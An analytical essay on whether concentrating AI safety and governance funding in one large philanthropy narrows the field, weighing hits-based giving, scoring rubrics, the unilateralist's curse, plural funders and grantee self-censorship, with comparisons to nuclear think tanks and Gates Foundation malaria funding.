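Open Philanthropy's reviewers meant to trust the officer, so they did not judge independently in this way, which is why the 50/40/10 rule matters. On the tenth of a portfolio where Karnofsky and Tuna would defer completely, the officer's 20% is unchanged. On the rest, an unorthodox grant had to excite them, or seem like it might if they knew more. Senior staff with discretionary pools can also skip these reviews on some grants. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a 2025 restatement of the policy, reports that one grant took three days from proposal to approval.

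### When a failed grant does harm

A loose rule works well only if failures are cheap. Take 100 unorthodox proposals that cost $1 million each. Ten would be hits worth $13 million apiece, for a net gain of $12 million, and ninety would achieve nothing. Evaluators approve a hit with probability 0.2 and a dud with probability 0.1, so they are harsh but have some ability to tell the two apart. If any one of five evaluators can approve a grant, the expected net gain is

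10 × 0.67 × $12 million − 90 × 0.41 × $1 million = about $44 million.

Now let each dud also do $3 million of harm, for example by helping to bring in a bad law.

| Who has to approve | Net gain if duds achieve nothing | Net gain if duds also do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | $44 million | −$67 million |
| A single evaluator | $15 million | −$12 million |
| A majority of five | $6 million | $4 million |

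When failures only waste money, the loosest of the three rules is the best and the majority vote is the worst, but the order reverses when failures do harm. This fits a more general result from Sah and Stiglitz. They proved that a committee should require less than a majority to approve a project if an unscreened project is worth accepting on average and members reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones. If both conditions are reversed, it should require more than a majority.

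(The loose rule also needs a large budget. It funds about 44 of the 100 proposals, while the majority vote funds one or two and gets more for each dollar. A small foundation might sensibly prefer the vote, but Coefficient Giving has had more trouble finding good projects than finding money.)

AI governance resembles the right-hand column more than most causes do. In an example from Open Philanthropy's 2020 statement on sign uncertainty, a 20% chance of harm doubled the cost of a unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy concluded that hits-based giving can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but fewer that make things worse. It also said that sign uncertainty came up more often in AI governance than in some of its other areas, such as technical work on AI alignment. This weakens the defenders' appeal to hits-based giving in AI governance.

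Long shots are especially sensitive to this problem. Karnofsky's risky grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Add a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, and its expected benefit halves:

0.10 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 deaths prevented.

At a 10% chance of harm, the benefit disappears. The grant in the 2020 example had a 40% chance of success, so it took a 20% chance of equal harm to halve its value. Nobody can estimate to within five percentage points how likely a proposal for an AI treaty is to backfire. A cautious funder will tend to reject such a proposal if it is also unlikely to succeed, even though hits-based giving is supposed to look for that kind of possible success.

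Defenders can fairly say that this applies more to advocacy than to research. A paper arguing for an unpopular treaty does little damage unless somebody acts on it, and by then other people will have had time to criticise it. Research is also the main way to find out whether a policy would help or hurt, and Open Philanthropy made finding that out a priority. The distinction is imperfect, since Open Philanthropy worried that CSET, a research centre, might cause premature regulation just by drawing attention to AI. But refusing a grant can do harm too, because officials who do not hear from one group will hear from another, and a funder that ignores this risk will be too cautious.

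The 2025 restatement is more cautious than the original essay in a few respects. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and cites this as a practical reason to favour a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. It looks for grantees with strong track records, clear goals and "legible outputs", and it declines a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. A trial of a new auditing method would easily pass that test, but a study of whether the field has framed its problem wrongly might not, because its author could hardly know in advance what a good result would be.

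### Unusual by whose standards

Karnofsky imagined an ideal hit as an important idea in which Open Philanthropy saw potential and most of the world did not. The danger from transformative AI was such an idea in 2016. A scholar who wanted to study it was unorthodox in most university departments but conventional at Open Philanthropy. The charge of narrowing concerns researchers in the opposite position, whose work may seem reasonable to many outsiders but unpromising to the funder. Hits-based giving helps them only if a programme officer disagrees with the organisation's prevailing view.

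Karnofsky accepted that such disagreement might be scarce. In the 2016 essay he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not put extremely high weight on avoiding intellectual "bubbles" and "echo chambers". He used himself as an example, since he was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and lived with friends who shared that interest. He wanted such connections disclosed, and he wanted staff to look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without social ties to the applicant. He still expected some grants to attract strong support from friends of the staff and little interest from anyone else, and he was prepared to recommend them.

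This is candid and may be right for a funder that wants hits, but it is a poor defence against the charge of narrowing, because approval rates depend on what the staff's circle believes. An idea that is popular in the circle might have far more than a 20% chance with each officer, while one that the circle considers confused might have 1%. At 1%, there would be a 95% chance that all five officers rejected the idea, even if each were free to approve it alone. Giving officers more discretion would therefore barely help such an idea, but adding a funder from outside the circle might.

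The successes that Coefficient Giving cites for its approach don't settle the matter. They include grants from 2017 onwards to David Baker's laboratory for protein design, early support for campaigns to allow more housebuilding, and corporate campaigns that won cage-free pledges from over 2,700 companies. These were real gambles, and Baker went on to share a Nobel Prize. But Baker was already a leader in his field, and none of the examples comes from AI governance. (The page also lists failures, including pandemic policy work for which most of the proposed government funding never came through.)

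For governance, Open Philanthropy looked to an older case. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report, by Ash Carter and colleagues, warned about nuclear weapons in the disintegrating Soviet Union. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law that year to help secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated over 7,600 warheads. But Carter and his colleagues were well-connected experts, and the senators' own staff were already working on a similar scheme. The case therefore shows that governance research can achieve a great deal, but not that a funder has to back outsiders to achieve it.

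### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders should publish formal criteria and score each application against them, rather than rely on discretion. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that could no longer pay its staff and stopped work after Open Philanthropy, Longview and several smaller funders turned it down. He also believed that the field needed far more advocacy and less research. Both gave him a motive to criticize the funders, but his argument deserves attention, partly because he had run a system of the kind he proposed.

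For five years he had helped referee competitions for grants to homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the scoring in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges assessed anything that couldn't be counted, and the organisers made the final scores public.

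Green-Lowe thought this protected decisions from bias. A grantmaker who has to award points for specific achievements cannot favour a friend or a familiar type of project without writing down something false, which most people in charitable work would hate to do. He thought this protection was especially necessary in AI governance because grantmakers there get so little feedback. A funder of malaria control can track the number of cases, but nobody can observe whether a paper on licensing made a catastrophe less likely. Years of experience may therefore do little to improve a grantmaker's intuition.

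This is Green-Lowe's most damaging point against hits-based giving, which relies on the judgement of the best-informed person. Karnofsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same difficulty. He wrote in 2017 that philanthropists usually have no quick or straightforward way to measure performance, so someone has to use subjective judgement, and it should be whoever knows the subject best. Green-Lowe would presumably reply that knowing a subject is different from knowing which grants in it will work.

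Green-Lowe also published his rejection letter from Open Philanthropy. In it, the funder praised his group's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and said its lobbying record was not strong enough. The letter contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, and Green-Lowe could connect the letter to three of them at most. He could not tell how the funder had compared his group with the research organisations it chose to support.

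Karnofsky had set out the case against formal criteria eight years earlier. Applicants learn to write proposals to get through the process, and once some do, others may have to follow. Fixed criteria also cannot accommodate work that their designers did not anticipate, even if it is better than what the designers had in mind. He thought such systems could be excellent for funders that mainly aim to avoid unfairness or poor-quality work, as many government agencies must, but were much less suitable for finding hits.

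Karnofsky also worried that when donors judge projects themselves, programme officers who have to convince them of each project's merits often recommend the grants they can easily justify rather than the ones they think best. In 2016 he made a similar point about public explanations of grants, and it applies to rubrics as well. A study of chip exports can do well on a rubric that scores earlier papers, a named audience and a planned number of briefings, but an inquiry into whether export controls are the wrong subject altogether would score badly on all three.

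Green-Lowe answered many of these objections. A funder worried that advocates might pad their record with pointless meetings can score the quality of the meetings as well as the number. A grantmaker could override the total score after explaining in writing why it was misleading. Grantmakers with different priorities could each publish their own criteria, so his proposal does not require a committee. He estimated that about half a per cent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance would pay for at least $600,000 a year of work on rubrics.

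With these allowances, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Open Philanthropy had no rubric, but according to Wiblin and Harris's interview, its programme officers had to write down what was special about a grant, the best case against it, and numerical predictions of how it would turn out. Green-Lowe wanted applications scored with points, and he wanted applicants to see the criteria and the results. Disclosure is the better half of his proposal. A funder can tell applicants which consideration counted against them without averaging anybody's opinions, though some would use the information to game the next round.

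Scoring proposals with points is riskier for unorthodox work, particularly when a funder averages the scores. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller funders that rejected Green-Lowe's group, has used a scale from −5 to +5 and at one stage required an average of 2.9. Under that rule, a proposal that three managers each score at 3 gets funded, while one that they score at 5, 0 and 0 averages 1.7 and fails, even though it is the only one of the two that anyone considers outstanding. Green-Lowe called the fund's scoring a step in the right direction and objected only that it lacked explicit criteria.

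Rubrics and discretion also help different applicants. Published criteria help capable people with fairly conventional projects, who can see how they will be judged without knowing anyone at the funder. Discretion helps people whom a programme officer already trusts to pursue an unorthodox idea. Someone with an unorthodox idea and no connection to the funder gets little from either, and would do better with several funders to try.

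## The defence that one large funder coordinates better than many

Five independent funders give any unusual proposal more chances of being funded than one does, even if the proposal is harmful. One argument for concentration itself starts from this risk. On this view, one experienced funder knows its grantees better than several smaller ones would, avoids paying twice for the same work, and can stop projects that a single enthusiastic donor would otherwise push through.

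### Knowledge, duplication and fixed costs

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving said that its staff had more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and followed their results, and grantees told them things that outsiders never heard. A new donor can't easily copy this. A funder that sees most of a field can also notice what is missing from it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2025) thought that most helpful activities probably had no significant project behind them. His examples included policy work in many neglected countries.

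Few people can evaluate AI safety grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend them full-time. He had worked on Coefficient Giving's governance team for two and a half years, spending about a third of his time on work other than grants, such as advising grantees on strategy and introducing potential collaborators. If one person needs three months to learn a new area, five funders working separately need fifteen months of scarce labour to learn what one funder could learn in three.

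Separate funders may also both give large grants to the same organisation, or each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay, which a sole funder has no reason to do. According to Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform run by Habryka's organisation, every donor would like to go last, because whatever the others cover leaves that donor more money for the projects that only they care about.

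The platform's remedy for duplication is much less drastic than merging the funders. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. A donor giving $30 million and another giving $10 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. Both can read all the applications, and almost all the evaluations, before committing any money. The platform and its evaluators together take 5% of the grants. A donor who hides an interest in a project could still leave the other to pay the full cost. But if 5% buys most of the coordination, avoiding duplication is a weak reason to want only one funder.

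### The unilateralist's curse

The argument about harmful projects is stronger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can carry out a project without the others. All the members want what is best for the world, but each judges the project separately and with some error. The project therefore goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, even if everyone else is opposed. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, for example, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

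In their model, a project has a true value V, and each of N funders sees V plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution of that error, meaning the probability that it falls below a given number. If V is negative, a single funder wrongly thinks the project worthwhile with probability

p = 1 − F(−V),

and at least one of the N funders does so with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and take a harmful project with V = −1. One funder would back it with probability 0.16. With five funders, the probability that somebody backs it is

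1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58, or 58%.

None of the five is selfish or biased towards action. The harm comes from letting the highest of five estimates decide.

The danger of a mistaken grant depends on what checks follow it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but pointed out that later checks often catch an optimist's mistake. A chemist who sends forward a promising malaria molecule despite signs of side effects does little damage, because years of testing follow. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he said future AI fits all three. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calls for donors who will take risky bets and back public campaigns quickly, before political opportunities pass. Such a donor could do a lot of good, but is also the kind whose mistakes cause the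 harm in the unilateralist's curse.

### Whether the remedies favour a single funder

Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. The group can share its evidence and reasoning, though this takes time and may not end in agreement. Each member can lower a favourable estimate of a project by asking what it is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably. Or members can keep their own opinions but base their actions on an existing institution's decision, a majority vote, or a guess at how such a vote would go.

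One version of deference does hand the decision to a single person. If only the tallest member of the group may act, the curse disappears, because there is no longer a highest estimate to pick out. A field with one funder works in much the same way, with the richest in place of the tallest. But the paper's authors found the rule unattractive, since it offers no protection against the tallest person's own errors, and in their calculations a majority vote did better. The same assumptions give these results for a project worth −1 and a project worth +1:

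| How the decision is made | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five funders can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One funder decides alone | 16% | 16% |
| Five funders take a majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Five funders act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |

A lone funder is much safer than five who ignore one another, but much worse than five who vote or pool what they know. It also rejects one good project in six, which is the kind of error critics have in mind when they complain about blind spots.

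Even funders who never speak can beat the lone decider. The paper calculates that four of them should each refuse any project they value below 1, instead of below 0. Under that rule the harmful project goes ahead 9% of the time and the good one goes unfunded 6% of the time. (They do have to know roughly how many others could act, and trust them to be equally strict.)

A defender can answer that the lone funder is more experienced than any of the five. In this model, though, it would match their majority vote only if its typical error were about half that of each of the five. That could happen where the decision depends mainly on private information about grantees, but it is less plausible in AI governance, where, as Green-Lowe pointed out, grantmakers get little feedback.

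A dominant funder also lacks the power to stop most harmful projects. A dozen other sources of money remain, and a campaign that costs $400,000 needs only one of them. An institute that costs $36 million has almost no other source of funding, so Coefficient Giving can come close to vetoing large projects but not small ones. According to the paper, vetoes create the same curse in reverse, because when any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead, as sometimes happens in the United Nations Security Council.

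The paper on the unilateralist's curse also raises a historical objection to its own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it, and much recognised progress began with people who ignored their peers. The paper concedes that universal conformity might not have improved history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against it. The original paper offers two replies to the objection. Successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. The second reply is awkward for defenders of concentration, because if grantees and small donors already hesitate to cross a dominant funder, AI governance may have too little unilateral action rather than too much.

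### Where the new AI money should go

The choice between one funder and several became practical in 2026. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). A widely shared estimate puts the resulting giving at $37 billion or more a year, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

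AI governance research may receive little of this money. Anthropic says that its fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, and the only cause it has singled out is AI's effect on jobs. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Still, even 1% of $37 billion is close to what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, asked them to compare two versions of 2027. In one, Coefficient Giving is twice its present size. In the other, there are two Coefficient Givings. He preferred the second, partly on the monopsony argument and partly because a lone funder is a single point of failure, as grantees of the FTX Foundation had discovered. (He runs an advisory firm and a small global health fund, and told readers to discount his advice accordingly.)

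He conceded that new foundations may poach grantmakers from old ones or hire people who all think alike, and that they will probably choose grants less well at first, lose economies of scale, and spend time finding out what other funders support. Some poaching has already begun. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on disease, Stan reports, and Hazell left for Astralis, one of the more independent of the growing funders.

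Lewars considered the unilateralist's curse a serious objection, but argued that it supports having a handful of large professional funders rather than hundreds. He expected fewer than fifteen of comparable size. Even that few could make a mistake likely. If fifteen funders separately assess the project that is worth −1, the chance that at least one backs it is 93%, and with four funders it is about half. His better answer is that funders who discuss their assessments with each other are hardly acting unilaterally, whereas a lone funder has no peer who could talk it out of a mistake. One participant in another 2026 discussion cited Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI as a decision that looked terrible in hindsight.

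Lewars was right that the paper favours other remedies, but he went too far in saying that none of its remedies empowers a single decision-maker, since the rule about the tallest person does.

Two of the objections he faced also conflict, so a critic of plural funding can't press both at full strength. The curse is worst when funders make independent errors. If the new foundations hire from the same circle and share its errors, fifteen of them will behave more like two or three, and a harmful project will have fewer chances of being funded. A good project that the circle misjudges will also have fewer chances.

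How funders use each other's assessments therefore matters a lot. According to Stan, Berger says that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation already compare notes. If they exchange evidence and then judge for themselves, they move towards the bottom row of the table. If the smaller funder drops whatever the larger one rejected, the two are effectively making a single decision, with its 16% error in each direction. Donors can also produce this result unintentionally by delegating to the same adviser, since all their money then follows one judgement. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and Forethought's podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving.

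### Experience without enough staff

Coefficient Giving made its claim to unmatched experience in a recruitment notice, which warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to reconcile with how that fund operates. It hires people who know the field, gives them a month or two, and directs millions of dollars on their advice. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that if this kind of grantmaking was easy, Coefficient Giving should do it too, and if it was hard, the fund was doing harm and should stop.

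Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might want less of its money to come from Coefficient Giving, or its extra plans might be worthwhile but fall below the funder's bar. It might be waiting in a queue, or have found new uses for money too soon after its last grant for staff to look again. Alexander might also have missed a large grant that was approved but not yet widely known. In some cases Muehlhauser had specific information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether the fund's grantmakers would have decided differently with more time and context. In any case, most of the new hires' work would go into planning and active grantmaking.

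The private information is a real advantage of experience, but another participant suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of these reasons applied to which applicant. Unless grantees have spoken in confidence, funders can share what they know without one of them holding all the money. The queue and the missed second look are arguments against concentration, because they happen when too few people handle too much money. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or delayed for this reason. Alexander's dilemma is too stark, though, because temporary grantmakers may do well at topping up well-known organisations, which frees specialists for harder work. That division of labour needs at least two funders.

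Large funders may not be able to grow fast enough to end the shortage. Lewars doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, and noted that the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its current level. If he is right, donors who send everything to the most experienced funder will mostly add to the money it has yet to grant.

### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

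Funding delays had already set back technical safety research somewhat. Open Philanthropy's staff had come to think this research was more valuable but had been slow to act on that view. Open Philanthropy was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund existed while it caught up.

Peter Favaloro, who worked on the largest funder's technical grants, blamed its lateness on a shortage of grantmakers, which came partly from difficulty in hiring people with the right technical skills. The field therefore needed another organisation with people free to act, more than it needed a wiser programme officer. Economies of scale would predict that the funder with the most money and experience would act first, but a smaller one did.

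The case has limits. Favaloro added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start, so the delay may have done less harm than the admission suggests, although an overstretched team is also likely to overlook some projects. Open Philanthropy also recognised this gap, but in governance, where it often doubted whether a policy would help at all, a second funder would be most useful for work that the first saw no reason to support.

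Open Philanthropy said it typically advised donors on their independent giving instead of creating central pooled funds. It did not use its experience to argue for a monopoly, and it welcomed both Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund as sources of advice separate from its own.

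## Do grantees hold back when they depend on one funder?

Coefficient Giving's defenders are right that it leaves grantees free and that some grantees openly disagree with it, but we can't tell from those cases how many others kept quiet for fear of losing their next grant. Hands-off grantmaking is a good answer to the claim that grantees supply what the funder wants if they rarely hold back, but it changes little if they often censor themselves.

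Grantees may also be wrong about how the funder would react, and stay wrong for years. In his 2024 post as lukeprog, Muehlhauser warned that people cannot infer the funder's reasons from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had heard were mistaken. He meant this as a defence, and it is a good reason to be careful with rejected applicants' explanations, but grantees rely on the same guesses to predict the funder's reaction. An institute that wrongly believes a rival lost its grant for criticising Moskovitz will avoid criticising him, and so will never find out that it could have done so safely.

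### Testimony from inside the field

The most detailed account comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who released the paper "Democratising Risk" in 2021. They argued that research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" approach. About 20 people, possibly more, reviewed drafts, and Cremer and Kemp chose roughly half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. They released the 28th version.

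Cremer and Kemp said that some reviewers tried to stop their paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Senior scholars told them in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut people off from the movement's money, including Open Philanthropy's. Other people thanked them for writing a paper that they would not have dared to write. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously, and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

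This is the best evidence from inside the field, because the fear was specifically about funding and several people acted on it. But it is one side's account, and the scholars it describes are anonymous. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fears were justified. They also found that the reviewers who identified most strongly with effective altruism reacted worst, so loyalty may explain some of the hostility. The paper was also about existential risk in general, which only partly overlaps with AI governance.

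The public reaction was much friendlier than the private warnings. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund other in-depth criticism. Another reader, who disagreed with many of the paper's claims, could not see why anyone had advised against publishing it. The senior scholars may therefore have overestimated how badly funders would react, but authors who took their advice would still have withheld their criticism.

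A later group of critics cited their own post as a second example, saying that commenters had admitted to keeping quiet for fear of losing access to funding and to the movement's social spaces. These admissions are more direct evidence than reports of other people's fears, but they come only from people who chose to reply.

Habryka's testimony is more mixed. Replying to Muehlhauser, he agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but he thought this was much less true of Good Ventures. His "honest best guess" was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well decide whether a grant went through, while criticising Open Philanthropy carried a much smaller risk. He gave no example of a grant lost in this way. Elsewhere he argued that Open Philanthropy would never state such constraints openly, and that organisations which missed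 the hint would get less and less money. This claim is hard to test because almost any cut in funding would fit it. In the same discussion he listed people who he believed could no longer get funding for their most important work, but he began adding exceptions within hours.

Another participant described strong pressure to "check in" with others before saying or doing anything. Checking in is one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but it could also stop people from publishing criticism. Nobody in the discussion could say how often it had either effect.

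Lewars provides the weakest evidence. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He does not say any of them changed their plans, and a company with one large customer would ask the same question. His fund works on global health, so the meetings may not have been about AI.

On the other side, Habryka's concession about Open Philanthropy is strong evidence, because he had lost funding and had good reason to say the opposite. Hanson got a small addition to his grant a year after it began, but he was disputing the funder's forecasts, not its power over the field. A better example for the defence would be a grantee who attacked that power and then had a large grant renewed, but Open Philanthropy's defenders have not named one.

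### Donors and nuclear weapons analysts

Researchers have studied the problem more carefully in neighbouring fields. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined think tanks that work on foreign policy and defence. They took the top 40 in each category from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave 53 think tanks because some appeared in both. They dropped seven that disclosed too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption, leaving 45.

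Egeland and Pelopidas checked whether the 45 think tanks received money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, or from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. Of the think tanks, 58% listed such companies as donors, 91% listed such governments, and 56% listed both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 took money from at least one of these sources. Their percentages imply a total of 42 (26 + 41 − 25), perhaps because some of the think tanks belonged to governments and did not list donations in the usual way.

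A donation does not prove influence, so in 2020 and 2021 they also interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all nine considered self-censorship a problem for the field. The analysts avoided topics more often than they changed conclusions. Direct interference was rarer, but one analyst had resigned after pressure from a main funder ended a project, and another had worked at a think tank that went bankrupt when its largest donor, a government, withdrew.

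Two of the grant managers, who had no reason to feel aggrieved, confirmed what the analysts suspected. One, at a defence contractor, said the company hoped recipients would hesitate to contradict its interests. The other, who had worked for a foreign ministry, said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse future funding.

Egeland and Pelopidas did not try to interview a representative sample, and some interviewees suggested other people to interview, who may have shared their complaints. They say their results make the influence of funding plausible but do not prove it.

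For AI governance, the analysts' behaviour is more relevant than the donors' motives. Coefficient Giving does not sell weapons, and there is no evidence that it uses future grants to deter criticism. But its grantees also need their grants renewed, and analysts can avoid a topic without being threatened. The study is much less useful for judging whether concentration makes this worse, because many of the think tanks it covered had many donors and their staff still held back.

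The analysts disagreed about whether more donors would help. One said that having to satisfy several donors reduced every argument to a bland consensus, while another thought having several donors made analysts freer. Both could be right. Suppose an institute with a $4 million budget is considering a paper, and each donor has a 5% chance of withdrawing over it, independently of the others.

| | One donor gives $4 million | Five donors give $800,000 each |
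|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one donor | 5% | 23% |
| Chance of losing the whole budget | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |

With five donors, the institute is more likely to lose some money but will almost certainly survive. A director who hates losing any donor would be more timid with five, and one who mainly fears closing would be bolder. If four of the donors always copy the fifth, the institute again has a 5% chance of losing everything.

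Longer grants may also help. One analyst was somewhat reassured because the think tank's main funder could not easily withdraw. By that standard, CSET was well protected when it started, but a founder on one of Project Tailwind's short grants is not.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

Malaria research in the 2000s is closer to AI governance in that its dominant funder was a foundation trying to save lives. In February 2008 a memo by Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, became public. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), he feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance would weaken peer review and that the foundation would take over the WHO's role in making policy. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation had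 put $1.2 billion into malaria since 2000.

Kochi wrote that linked funding had locked many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". He added, in a passage quoted in *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, that "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". This worry differs from fear of the funder, because scientists who share a funder may go easy on one another even if the funder would welcome harsh reviews. AI governance could easily have the same problem, because it is a small field and Coefficient Giving's grantees are often the natural reviewers of each other's work.

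The foundation denied that it held any researchers captive. Tadataka Yamada, who ran its global health programme, said it encouraged a lot of external review, and the WHO described the memo as the view of one department. Six months later, the Seattle Times published a longer investigation, *Not many speak their mind to world's biggest donor* (Doughton, 2008). Yamada told the newspaper that all global health grants over $1 million got outside review. He also acknowledged that it was nearly impossible to find advisers without a conflict of interest, since almost everyone in global health had the foundation's money or wanted it.

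Doughton found plenty of signs of fear. Mark Kane, who had led a vaccination programme funded by the foundation, said it would be "suicidal" for anyone who wanted a grant to criticise it publicly. The writers of a blog about the foundation stayed anonymous for fear of lawsuits and lost funding. Most of the few open critics worked at universities or think tanks and did not need its money. But Stephen Gloyd, a professor at the University of Washington, had received $1 million from the foundation and still called its approach "a huge opportunity lost". (Kochi was no longer in his post by then. The WHO said he was on leave, for reasons unrelated to his comments.)

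Kochi's department also had a dispute with researchers whom the foundation funded. D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, reconstructed it from 29 interviews and internal documents. The researchers were testing a preventive malaria treatment for infants, and had formed a consortium in 2003 with the declared aim of getting it into policy. A first trial had found that it cut malaria episodes by 59%. A WHO expert group recommended the treatment in 2006 but withdrew the recommendation a year later, after new trials reported severe adverse reactions. The foundation commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine, and that review was favourable. WHO's experts did not endorse the treatment until April 2009.

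This history is less alarming than the memo. Across all the trials, the treatment prevented about 30% of episodes, half the original figure. The foundation had paid for this research, but its grantees still published results that hurt their own campaign. The WHO's experts held out for 18 months against the largest funder in the field, and interviewees doubted that the foundation's separate review had influenced them. But the WHO had its own authority to make recommendations. AI governance has no institution quite like it, so a dominant funder's favoured idea might meet less resistance there.

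Grantees sometimes also defend a funder in public. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to The Lancet, recipients of large malaria awards objected that a critical analysis of the foundation's grants ignored organisations that received the money indirectly, many of which could have been in poorer countries. The objection is reasonable and may well be sincere, but a reader can't tell whether other grantees agreed with the critics and decided not to write.

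*Private capital in a public field* (Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint, 2026) reports similar pressures in more recent interviews with 11 people about foundations' influence on German global health policy. One interviewee said that an organisation whose staff would lose their jobs without the Gates Foundation's money will take it and "swallow critique", but added that this was a problem of the whole sector, not of one foundation. Several people refused to take part because they feared being identified or harmed professionally. But most of those who did not take part worked for governments or the foundations themselves, so their refusals are weak evidence about grantees.

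### Weighing the defenders' answers

Defenders of Coefficient Giving can reply that every funder has preferences, and that governments and universities also encourage conformity. The nuclear interviews support this reply, since some of the worst behaviour came from governments. But even if university referees are as intolerant as programme officers, they may dislike different things, so a paper that fails with one group may succeed with the other.

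They can also point out that the complaints often come from people whom the funder has disappointed, such as Habryka. But the sample is also skewed the other way, because a grantee who is happy with her funding and afraid of losing it will seldom volunteer a complaint. The scholars who warned Cremer and Kemp were established figures, and the grant managers in the nuclear study worked for funders. Critics sometimes argue that fear explains why there are so few examples. It may, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone were afraid.

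The evidence makes it likely that some AI governance grantees avoid criticising their main funder or its donors. The evidence that they also avoid research topics is weaker and rests mostly on the comparison with nuclear analysts. There is little reason to think that they falsify or reverse their findings, and in the malaria trials, grantees published bad news. But avoiding topics would be enough to narrow the field, even if every published conclusion were honest.

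### What would settle the matter

An anonymous survey would be the most direct test, and other foundations already use one. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Grantee Perception Report* is a confidential survey that compares a funder with its peers, and a companion version covers declined applicants. The Hewlett Foundation has commissioned the survey regularly since 2003. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) summarises results from both grantees and declined applicants. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published anything similar.

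The Gates Foundation commissioned such a survey soon after the Kochi affair. According to Devex, it covered 1,544 grantees active in the year to May 2009, and 66% replied. They gave the foundation below-average ratings and complained of unclear goals, confusing decisions, high staff turnover and inconsistent communication. So about a thousand grantees answered questions in confidence at a time when few would criticise the foundation openly.

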